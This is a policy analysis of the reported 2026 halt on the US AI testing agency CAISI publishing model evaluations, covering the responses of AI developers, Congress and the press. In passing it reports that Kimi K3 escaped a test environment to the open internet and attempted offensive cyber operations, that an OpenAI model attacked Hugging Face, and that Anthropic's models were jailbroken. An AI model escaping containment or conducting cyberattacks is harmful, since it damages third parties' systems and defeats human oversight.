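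Federal agencies may benefit from CAISI's work without a public report. According to NIST's list, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through a programme called USAi. Hospitals, state governments and small software companies have no such arrangement, and they are the buyers least able to run serious tests themselves.

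Legislators are in a different position because the executive branch can brief them in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such briefings in May. The group was blunter by September, when it and 19 other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models could do, and asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

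Restoring CAISI's old practice would not have resolved that complaint, because CAISI had never published a report on a model before the model was released. The signatories were asking for a new system and did not mention CAISI or the directive in their letter.

### Whether silence costs CAISI staff and standing

CAISI can't order a company to do anything, so its influence depends on whether people respect its work. If it can't make that work public, it may have more trouble recruiting good researchers, who usually expect to publish, and other officials may find the agency easier to ignore. Transformer gave the fullest version of this argument in July and listed the directive as one of three ways the administration had sidelined CAISI. The other two were the deletion of the May announcement about testing agreements and the White House's removal in April of CAISI's new head, former Anthropic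 researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job.

Later departures from CAISI fit this argument, but their timing alone does not show that the directive caused them. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving CAISI without a permanent head. By November other staff had left as well, according to ABC News, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. But CAISI had lost its first director of the year before the directive existed, and its staff had plenty of other reasons to feel unwelcome. In July, a month into the reported halt, Transformer found that people still rated CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff included Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

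UK AISI, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer judged it more influential within its own government than CAISI is in the US. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. A testing body can therefore get public credit without publishing its own report, if the developer chooses to give it. CAISI used to get such credit too. In September 2025 NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work.

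UK AISI has advantages over CAISI besides publishing more. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Given these differences, a handful of reports probably explains little of the gap in influence.

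Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the United States should be able to do the kind of work CAISI's British counterpart does. He discussed two remedies, a modest increase in funding and a bill that would write CAISI's duties into law. He thought the extra money would let CAISI continue similar work, "but maybe a little bit better".

The critics' argument about standing depends less than their others on how much CAISI had published before June. A researcher deciding whether to join may care more about the chance to publish next year than about the number of past reports. The argument assumes that reports on models matter to staff in a way that methods papers, which CAISI continued to issue, do not. Nobody has published evidence on that. ABC News reported that some people expect closer White House control to help CAISI instead, because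 it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Whether officials could bury awkward findings

Officials who control publication can withhold a result because it is embarrassing but say they withheld it because it was dangerous. The result might embarrass an official rather than the company, for example if an American model scores poorly just after the official praised it, or scores well while the official is in a dispute with its developer.

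In one such dispute earlier in 2026, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", Gizmodo noted. Other parts of the government test Anthropic's models. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that reviewers from a government body should step aside if that body was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the company under review. Keeping results secret makes such a rule harder to enforce, because outsiders can't tell whether a harsh verdict was deserved.

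Findings were already being published selectively before June. After 2024, the only public reports were on Chinese models, a choice that suited the administration. If the Journal's sources were right, the directive gave White House officials control over what was published. Khanna had complained of selective publication even in the later reports on Chinese models, citing reporting that CAISI had stopped including some of its findings on manipulated content.

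None of these critics named a result that officials had suppressed to avoid embarrassment. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, since outsiders wouldn't know about a result that had been successfully suppressed. A rule that officials adopt before they know the results offers better protection. CAISI took this approach in its V4 Pro evaluation, choosing the benchmarks before seeing any scores. The public catalogue that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would do something similar for publication. Findings would be published by default, and officials could withhold one only under a stated exception.

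Concern about who controls the findings grew later in the year, after officials asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful technology. She was responding to the new reporting line, not the June order. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already raised a broader worry about outside interests influencing the administration.

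### Secrecy or poor coordination

Egan and Brundage disagreed about what was wrong with the halt. Egan's objection implies that the fault was secrecy, so a government that published nothing would be doing something wrong even if its agencies worked well together. Brundage's remark suggests that the halt resulted from the White House and CAISI working against each other, in which case better relations might end it.

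Some later reporting supports Brundage. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, and that a White House official spoke of coordination problems. But the same story complicates Brundage's diagnosis, because a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been around April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with him.

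If Cairncross accepted the invitation, he was already helping to run CAISI when he and others told it to stop publishing. The directive would then look more like a decision by one of CAISI's own managers than one office silencing another, and closer cooperation would be no reason to expect the reports to return. If he didn't accept, Brundage's reading is more plausible. Both officials spoke anonymously, and each had an obvious interest in how the story was told. Commerce benefits from seeming generous, and the White House benefits from there being a problem that its takeover would solve.

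Coordination between agencies could have prevented some of the confusion of that spring, such as Commerce announcing agreements that it then had to take off its website. It could not have settled whether the public should see the results, because agencies that work well together can still decide to withhold them. That would leave the statistician or the small software company no better off than if the agencies disagreed.

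## How AI developers responded

No statement on the June directive has turned up from any of the six largest American AI developers. Their 2026 statements about CAISI either predate the Journal's story or don't mention it. Some press coverage makes the order of events easy to confuse. Gizmodo ended its account of the halt by noting that OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. In November, ABC News mentioned what seems to be the same call right after describing the questions Congress asked in August about the missing reports. OpenAI's proposal is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, so it wasn't a reply to the news of the halt.

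### What OpenAI asked for on 2 June

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for a federal law, proposed turning CAISI in stages into the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would first make CAISI permanent by statute and give it enough money to do its work, though OpenAI did not say how much. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, according to ABC News. Its director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official, and it would be able to hire quickly and pay competitively, under rules like those Congress wrote for the CHIPS semiconductor programme. The national security agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also get access to classified computers. The executive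 order had instead put the security agencies in charge and given NIST a consulting role.

Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and recommend fixes but could not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine the largest developers periodically. OpenAI wanted the assessors to send their findings to CAISI and to start with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

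Although OpenAI was enthusiastic about CAISI, its blueprint did not ask for CAISI to publish its own reports. It would instead require developers to "publicly disclose evaluation findings and how they responded". Congress could therefore adopt the whole blueprint and leave the June directive in force. The public would still learn more about American models than it had since 2024, because disclosure would be compulsory, but the information would come from the companies whose models CAISI had tested.

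OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a strong federal tester. Under the blueprint, the new law would override state laws on the same risks, so developers would face one set of rules. OpenAI already favored national testing in August 2024, when it signed its first agreement with the US institute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that it was important that such testing "happens at the national level", SC Media reported.

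The day after the blueprint appeared, Altman visited the White House and wrote on X that the new executive order "gets the balance right". According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI. Lehane also wanted to know how capable a model would have to be to fall under the new process, a threshold the order left to a classified benchmark.

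### Other companies and trade groups before the halt

On 5 May, the day CAISI announced its three new agreements, Microsoft explained why it was working with the unit in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company said that testing for national security risks needs expertise that only governments and institutions such as CAISI have. It planned to develop test methods, datasets and workflows with CAISI and NIST, and compared the work to checking whether airbags and brakes hold up in a crash. Microsoft said testing would build public trust and promised to share what it learned, but made no promise about what CAISI would share.

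Google DeepMind and xAI signed agreements on the same day. NIST named both companies in its announcement but quoted neither. We found no statement about CAISI from either company.

Two trade associations had backed CAISI earlier in 2026. In February, the Software & Information Industry Association said the country "must empower" NIST and CAISI, in a statement supporting a Senate bill (SIIA's *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). On 5 May, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for the science of evaluation (BSA, 2026). He was addressing nearly the same question the White House was then deciding, and the executive order went against his view four weeks later. Neither association seems to have commented on the halt in publication.

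### After 9 June

An OpenAI employee who posts online as roon wrote that "this seems like a terrible development". This was the only reaction from inside a developer, and it was a personal view that OpenAI did not adopt as a position.

Anthropic published a policy proposal on 10 June, the day after the Journal's story, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The 19-page document was almost certainly finished before the story ran and doesn't mention CAISI or the halt, but its recommendations are relevant to the halt. Anthropic (2026) proposed that every large developer should publish a risk report at least twice a year and engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of it. Evaluators would have to protect confidential material, including "matters of national security", but would otherwise be mostly free to publish what they liked, including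 criticism of the developer.

Anthropic also proposed that a developer could remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a public document only if it said what kind of material it had removed. The evaluator would then comment on whether the cuts were justified. Under the plan, a government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's work. If the agency also took on the evaluator's duties, it would publish its reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the June directive. However, the security exception is broad enough that an official could use it to justify much of what the White House did.

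On its policy page that month, Anthropic said it already submitted its systems to CAISI before release and had argued for "well-funded teams" inside NIST. It too put the legal duty to publish test results on companies.

Two weeks after the halt, Reuters relayed a New York Times report of 23 June that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the government, and that the administration had approached it in confidential emails. Meta replied that it hoped "to sign the agreement soon", but said nothing about CAISI reportedly losing permission to publish. A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed to Quartz (2026) that CAISI was the unit that dealt with companies about these agreements, so it still had a role in recruiting developers after the halt.

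On 15 July, OpenAI published *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which again argued for strengthening CAISI and described it as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". Lehane did not mention the Journal's story, which had appeared five weeks earlier. He praised the administration's work on the testing framework and described OpenAI's talks with officials as constructive. His only complaint, a mild one, was that officials were testing models before they had finished the rules, and that companies needed a consistent process. He was less definite than the blueprint about what CAISI's role in that process should be, saying only that legislators should "carefully consider" it.

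No statement on the halt turned up from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

### What the testing agreements let a company see or stop

The full text of the agreements does not seem to be public. According to NIST, under the 2024 versions the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In May 2026 NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. It added that the agreements supported information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". CAISI took down this announcement three days later.

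These outlines omit the terms that matter most here: whether a company can read a report before CAISI publishes it, correct mistakes, remove trade secrets or refuse publication, and who owns the results.

Anthropic saw the institute's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model. Developers could also describe CAISI's work publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 posts that NIST recommended. It is unknown whether the renegotiated agreements still allow such descriptions.

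The missing terms affect how much blame the June directive deserves. If the agreements let developers refuse publication, CAISI's long silence on American models may have been partly the companies' choice, and lifting the directive might not bring such reports back. If not, the decision was the government's throughout. Congress or a reporter could settle this by obtaining one agreement.

Companies also faced some secrecy over the testing framework that the executive order called for. OpenAI had been in talks about it, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through it that day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others and did not plan to release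 it. The largest developers, whose objections would carry the most weight, therefore saw the rules, but Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing them.

### What a developer gains and loses from public results

Customers know that a developer has an interest in looking safe, so a good result from a government tester helps the developer more than the same result in its own system card. But a good result isn't guaranteed, as the jailbreak tests in the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

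Reports on Chinese models suited American companies much better than reports on their own. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compared it with higher-scoring American models and focused on DeepSeek's faults rather than theirs. OpenAI did especially well, since GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin. The comparison was less favorable to Anthropic, because GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.6 by 261 points, which on CAISI's scale means about four times the odds of solving any given task. If the directive covered Chinese models, it briefly stopped the kind of report that American developers had most reason to like.

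The executive order made some scores riskier to publish. A high hacking score had mostly indicated a capable model, but after 2 June it could also suggest that the model fell into the government's new category of covered frontier models. Nobody outside the process knew the threshold for that category.

Weaknesses could do a developer even more harm. Within days of Fable's release on 9 June, the government's order after the Amazon jailbreak made Anthropic block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The German broadcaster DW called the order potentially a major setback for Anthropic's plan to go public later that year. CAISI's publications had nothing to do with this, but companies that saw it happen had good reason to prefer learning of a jailbreak privately, with time to fix it.

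Trade secrets are a narrower worry. Anthropic gave a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of what an evaluator should keep confidential. A report can give test scores without revealing any of these. An unreleased model is a harder case, because a competitor could learn from the report that the model exists and what it does well.

Private testing gives a developer most of the practical benefit without these risks. CAISI finds the flaws, and the company fixes them and decides how much to tell its customers. Some critics feared that closer White House control could lead officials to mute findings "in deference to the tech industry", according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Nobody has shown that developers asked for the halt, but they had less to lose from it than researchers did.

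### Why a company might back CAISI and leave the halt alone

The two positions are consistent. The stronger CAISI in OpenAI's blueprint would have funding, skilled staff, classified computers and a clear legal role, and a developer would benefit from these even if CAISI never published another report. Competent testers find more flaws and finish sooner, and with a single federal tester, a company would not have to deal with several agencies or fifty states.

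Developers also needed the administration's goodwill that summer. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's plans partly to avoid "more draconian steps". By July, officials were testing new models under rules they had not finished writing. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and then had to restrict its newest models, so a public quarrel over CAISI's reports would have added another conflict with the administration. Any company in that position might have had these reasons for not objecting publicly, but none of the six has said that it did, and some may have objected in private.

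Samuel Hammond complained that industry leaders relied on policy papers when they should have gone to the president. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Altman was at the White House six days before the Journal's story and Lehane had said openly that the company would press Trump to give CAISI the job. But Altman had also said publicly that the order struck the right balance, while the case for a different arrangement was in a nine-page document that few people outside Washington would read. Officials therefore had little reason to think the industry would fight for CAISI.

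A bigger problem with Hammond's remedy is that the papers did not ask for CAISI itself to publish its evaluations, which is what the directive stopped. OpenAI's paper called for developers to disclose the findings, and Anthropic's called for developers and independent evaluators to do so. If the White House had accepted every proposal in either paper, CAISI might have gained money and power but still had no duty to publish a report under its own name.

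## How members of Congress responded

Two members of Congress are known to have objected to the halt in writing. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had requested. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked the reports. Neither seems to have received a public answer. Meanwhile, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and leave publication to its director's discretion.

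### Budd's request to the White House

Budd addressed his letter of 26 June to Kratsios and to Cairncross, one of the officials reportedly behind the directive. He also sent it to Bessent, Lutnick, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, NSA director Joshua Rudd and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter therefore went to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA's parent department, which all had a part in the classified testing under the executive order, and to Commerce, which had lost the lead.

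Budd first argued that publication helps American research. AI companies already work with outside groups that probe their models for weaknesses, he wrote, and open findings help later researchers. He described CAISI as central to the government's efforts to encourage that work. By this argument, a CAISI report is useful even to people who will never use the model it evaluates, because they can learn from it how to test another one. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Budd cited, explained its scoring method in some detail. But much of that benefit comes from the method rather than the scores, and CAISI kept publishing papers on methods after the directive.

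He also argued that CAISI had shown "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones, and had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Both evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models. He had no recent report on an American model to cite, since the last one was eighteen months old.

Budd asked the officials who had stopped publication to "continue to allow" CAISI to work alongside other agencies and to let it publish "to the extent possible", which left those officials to decide what was possible. He did not ask why they had issued the directive, and he set no deadline. He asked for CAISI's "research" to be published, and the opening of his letter makes it fairly clear that he meant findings on frontier models, although a single methods paper might have met the literal request.

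*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a press release his office issued four days later, reproduced the letter but left the qualification out of its headline and summary. Anyone who read only those would think Budd had taken a stronger position than he had.

### Khanna's questions to the Commerce Department

Khanna, the ranking Democrat on the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking him to answer four questions by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He raised the halt only in the first question, where he asked for "the specific justifications" for each of three reported events: the White House's removal of two CAISI leaders, the deletion of documents about the testing agreements, and the block on model assessment reports.

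Most of the letter is about two other complaints. CAISI had no permanent director, and its latest reports on Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The accompanying press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), leads with both and mentions the halt only where it reproduces the questions. To show why propaganda mattered, Khanna cited Qu Yingpu, editor-in-chief of the Communist Party's flagship journal. In Khanna's paraphrase, Qu said in June that Chinese models were becoming an "action tool" that would let the party reach audiences worldwide.

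Khanna also raised Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. CAISI and UK AISI had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and a researcher reported in August that it had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna asked how the department would prevent similar incidents. He also asked how, without a permanent CAISI director, the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models, which some experts put only three to six months behind American ones. His last question, whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, did not cover publishing the results.

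The Kimi K3 passage makes the letter less effective as a protest against the halt. Khanna was quoting a joint evaluation that NIST published on its website in July, a month after officials reportedly stopped CAISI publishing. He did not explain how the evaluation could have appeared despite the halt, or ask whether the directive had covered only some models. Lutnick could therefore have replied that CAISI was publishing again without addressing American models.

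Khanna was careless about the departures too. He wrote early in the letter that Chris Fall had resigned, then in his first question that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Collin Burns. He presented the missing propaganda findings as part of the disorder at CAISI under changing leaders. The turnover may be related to those findings, but the lack of a director can't explain the June directive, because Fall was still in charge when it arrived. Khanna sent his questions to Lutnick, who would have had to justify an instruction that the Journal had attributed to White House officials.

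### Two arguments from China

Competition with China was central to both letters. Budd did not want American businesses to build on insecure Chinese software, and he valued public comparisons that helped them avoid it. Khanna was concerned about the answers Chinese models give users and about the hacking those models might do.

Budd and Khanna also judged the administration differently. Budd wrote as an ally who agreed with its efforts to protect critical infrastructure but wanted an adjustment. Khanna accused it of creating "a climate of unpredictable leadership and policy enforcement" at CAISI, but he judged it by Trump's own AI Action Plan, which calls for publishing evaluations of Chinese models.

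China was a convenient argument for both Budd, a Republican who could use it without attacking the president, and Khanna, a Democrat who could use the president's own plan against his officials. But it is a poor argument for publishing evaluations of American models, which were the reports the public most obviously lacked. Neither man mentioned their absence. Officials could have restored the only kind of report that Budd cited by allowing reports on Chinese models only, and they could have met Khanna's main demand about publication by putting the propaganda findings back in.

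Budd's point about helping American researchers also applies to American models, and his request covered frontier models in general. He therefore came closer than anyone else in Congress to supporting the critics on publishing results for American models. But he did not address the strongest reasons for withholding those results, which are that they might help an attacker or reveal the government's secret threshold. With the phrase "to the extent possible," he acknowledged that some findings should stay private but did not say which.

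### Replies, and when the questions began

No published reply to either letter has turned up, though departments sometimes answer members privately. Khanna could do little to force a reply because, as a ranking member, he belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena alone. Budd belonged to the Senate majority, but he had made a request without asking any question that required an answer.

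The Associated Press gave a misleading date for Congress's first response in a November story, also carried by ABC News, which said that Congress started asking in August why CAISI had stopped making its reports public. Budd, a senator from the president's own party, had written to object almost seven weeks before Khanna wrote, and only 17 days after the Journal's article. His office had publicised the letter by the end of June. The AP's sentence can be defended on a narrow reading, since Budd never asked "why", but it gives the impression that nobody in Congress reacted for two months. It also attributes to "Congress" a question that came from one congressman in the minority party.

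Members had a chance to question Kratsios, one of the two men Budd had written to, when he appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 July. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked him whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios said it needed more, because testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector and he wanted to attract them to government for "tours of duty".

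OpenAI had disclosed the day before that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's mission was urgent. FedScoop's account of the exchange doesn't mention anyone asking whether the public would see what CAISI learned. Democrats wrote separately about the administration's decision not to publish the testing framework, which was a different issue from the publication of CAISI's reports.

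### The bill that reached a committee vote

The House Science Committee had already had a chance to address publication. On 25 June, the day before Budd wrote his letter, it met to consider amendments to the AI Security and Innovation Act and approved the bill by 29 votes to none. Obernolte had introduced the bill a week earlier with three other Republicans, including the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee (*AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

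The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated a week after the Journal's story, would establish CAISI by statute for five years. CAISI would stay inside NIST and be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials. Its director would evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries and sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, but would have no power to regulate them. The director would also be entitled to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would make it harder for the White House to leave CAISI out, as it had in the executive order.

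The draft is much weaker on publication. Under a clause headed "optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". But the director must publish standards and guidelines and, within 180 days, a definition of the "covered frontier systems" that CAISI is to test. This public definition would improve on the executive order's secret threshold, although the two would not have to match.

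If this clause had been law in June, it might have given CAISI's director an argument against the directive, because it assigns the decision to the director alone. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the draft sets no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The White House had removed Collin Burns after four days. A director who wanted to keep the job could determine that publication was not appropriate, which would comply with the statute and satisfy the White House.

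The confidentiality clause could be a bigger obstacle to reports on American models. CAISI could not publish information a developer gave it under the bill without the developer's consent, and that information would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. This is reasonable for trade secrets, but it is less clear whether the clause would cover a test score. A company could argue that CAISI obtained the score only because the company had shared its model in confidence, and CAISI could answer that its own staff had produced the score.

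The bill would leave CAISI free to publish evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download, because their developers have given CAISI nothing that would require their consent. But it would give American developers grounds to contest reports on their own models.

The draft would keep Congress better informed than the public. Each year, the Commerce Secretary would have to send one committee in each chamber a report that compares American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and describes new capabilities that could affect national security. The draft does not require anyone to publish this report.

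At the markup, Obernolte replaced the text with a version that the committee described as making "conforming and technical changes". Members then offered seven amendments. Three passed, covering standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and tracking of AI systems that carry out AI research. Members withdrew the other four, which concerned money, hiring and child safety. According to the committee's summaries, none of the seven dealt with publication.

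Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup of 10 AI* (2026) and did not mention the halt in her prepared remarks. The committee, which unanimously supported CAISI, met sixteen days after the news and is not known to have tried to bring the reports back. Members may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the White House that could endanger a bill with support from both parties, though none is known to have given that reason.

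### Why the money stopped at $20 million

Members' reservations at the markup were mostly about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, double its current allocation. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

Obernolte called the figure in his bill "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the draft's limit of 15 on the technical experts CAISI could hire under special pay rules. Babin supported a higher budget but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress later. Lofgren told the committee she would have voted for the increase.

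Transformer reported a procedural reason, citing two people familiar with the discussions. A House rule keeps such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Transformer also reported that the rule had stopped the amendments before members formally introduced them. The committee's record contradicts that detail by listing the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn, but the ceiling may well explain why Obernolte withdrew it.

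A larger budget would let CAISI test more models and keep more staff. But it would not lead CAISI to resume publishing its reports, because no account of the directive attributes it to a lack of funds.

In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the committee vote of 25 June as the bill's latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, alone or as part of a larger bill. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

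### The larger draft and the bill that came out of it

Obernolte had begun with a more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act. On 4 June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft for public comment, which they had not yet introduced as a bill. The draft came out five days before the Journal's story, so it could not have been a response to the halt.

The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from the largest developers and their auditors, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would license private auditors, and every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a risk assessment, by the time they release it. They could remove material to protect trade secrets,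 public safety or national security. The largest developers would also have to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems but not to publish the results. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention a publication requirement either. Under the summary, auditors would report to CAISI and state attorneys general could request copies, but the public has no stated right to them. As in OpenAI's blueprint of the same week, the public would get its information mainly from developers. The draft would force more disclosure about American models than the June bill, because it would bind the companies regardless of what the White House told CAISI, but it would not protect CAISI's own reports.

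The draft met immediate opposition for reasons unrelated to CAISI. For three years, it would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Three Democrats who lead their party's AI commission in the House declined to support it on the day of its release, writing in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them, Foushee, co-sponsored the narrower CAISI bill two weeks later. By July, Transformer judged that the clause on state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, and the draft's sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

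On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced one of those parts as the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), traces the bill to the larger draft. In early September the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislation-tracking site LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

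## What the press said had stopped, and what CAISI went on to publish

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". By then CAISI had released three assessments of Chinese models since the June directive. It published all three within two months, compared with five in the eighteen months before the directive. The new reports appeared on NIST's website without any mention of the halt, so anyone following only the news could easily have missed that CAISI was publishing again.

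### How one article became the public story

The other outlets that reported the halt in June all relied on the Wall Street Journal's article and its unnamed sources, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Gizmodo, for example, asked the White House and CAISI for comment, got no immediate reply from either, and published a two-minute summary.

Gizmodo wrote in its headline that the White House was "defanging" CAISI "at the worst possible time". It presumably called the timing bad because Anthropic released a public version of Mythos that same week. The article's opening sentence described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public would see. Gizmodo also wrote that the administration had "largely given the AI industry what it wants" and was still working out how much oversight it would accept. Readers would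 naturally have taken the halt as a retreat from oversight.

"Defanged" in the headline is too strong for a unit that never had power over any company. Publishing was the one kind of pressure CAISI could apply, and it had not used it on an American developer since December 2024. The "fight" is only half supported, because Gizmodo's article reports officials complaining that the executive order gave CAISI's work to a new group but cites no official arguing that the public should keep seeing the results.

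Other coverage had a different focus. Hsiao's headline attributed the halt to a "national security push", which is closer to the reasons officials gave the Journal. In July, Transformer treated it as one episode in the sidelining of CAISI. In November, the Associated Press focused mainly on CAISI's new reporting line to the White House. It cited two former government officials for that news but gave no source for its opening statement that publication had stopped.

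### Three errors in the retelling

Three errors spread as people reposted the story, and each began as a slight shortening of something true.

Some accounts said CAISI had published 40 evaluations before the halt. NIST had said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40. The public could read five. Confusing completed evaluations with published ones makes the loss look about eight times as large as it was. Gizmodo wrote that CAISI evaluates frontier models before release and "shares information with the public about their capabilities". That was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that every test led to a public report.

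Other press accounts wrongly blamed the executive order itself for stopping CAISI from publishing. Officials gave that instruction in a separate, unpublished directive, and the order doesn't mention CAISI or its reports. Gizmodo correctly described a pause while officials put the order into effect. Because the directive is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it still applies, as they could with an executive order.

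The third error was describing the order's 30-day review as a legal requirement. Developers take part voluntarily, as Gizmodo said, and the government gets at most 30 days. Gizmodo did make a smaller, common mistake by counting the 30 days back from a model's "wider release" rather than its release to trusted partners. Anyone who believed the review was compulsory would have wrongly pictured the government taking test results from unwilling companies and then hiding them.

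### What CAISI released after 9 June

NIST's website lists CAISI's releases newest first but without dates, so the dates here come from other sources. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. The third assessment covered Z.ai's next model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's American competitor Anthropic, dates that assessment to 17 September.

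| Released in 2026 | Subject | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Assessment of general ability, hacking ability, security and safeguards |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Preliminary assessment of hacking ability, with UK AISI |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | Assessment of hacking ability |
| 16 October | Incidents during AI training and testing | Voluntary guidance, with the NSA and CISA |
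| Mid-October to early December | Measuring uplift | Draft guidance, open for comment |

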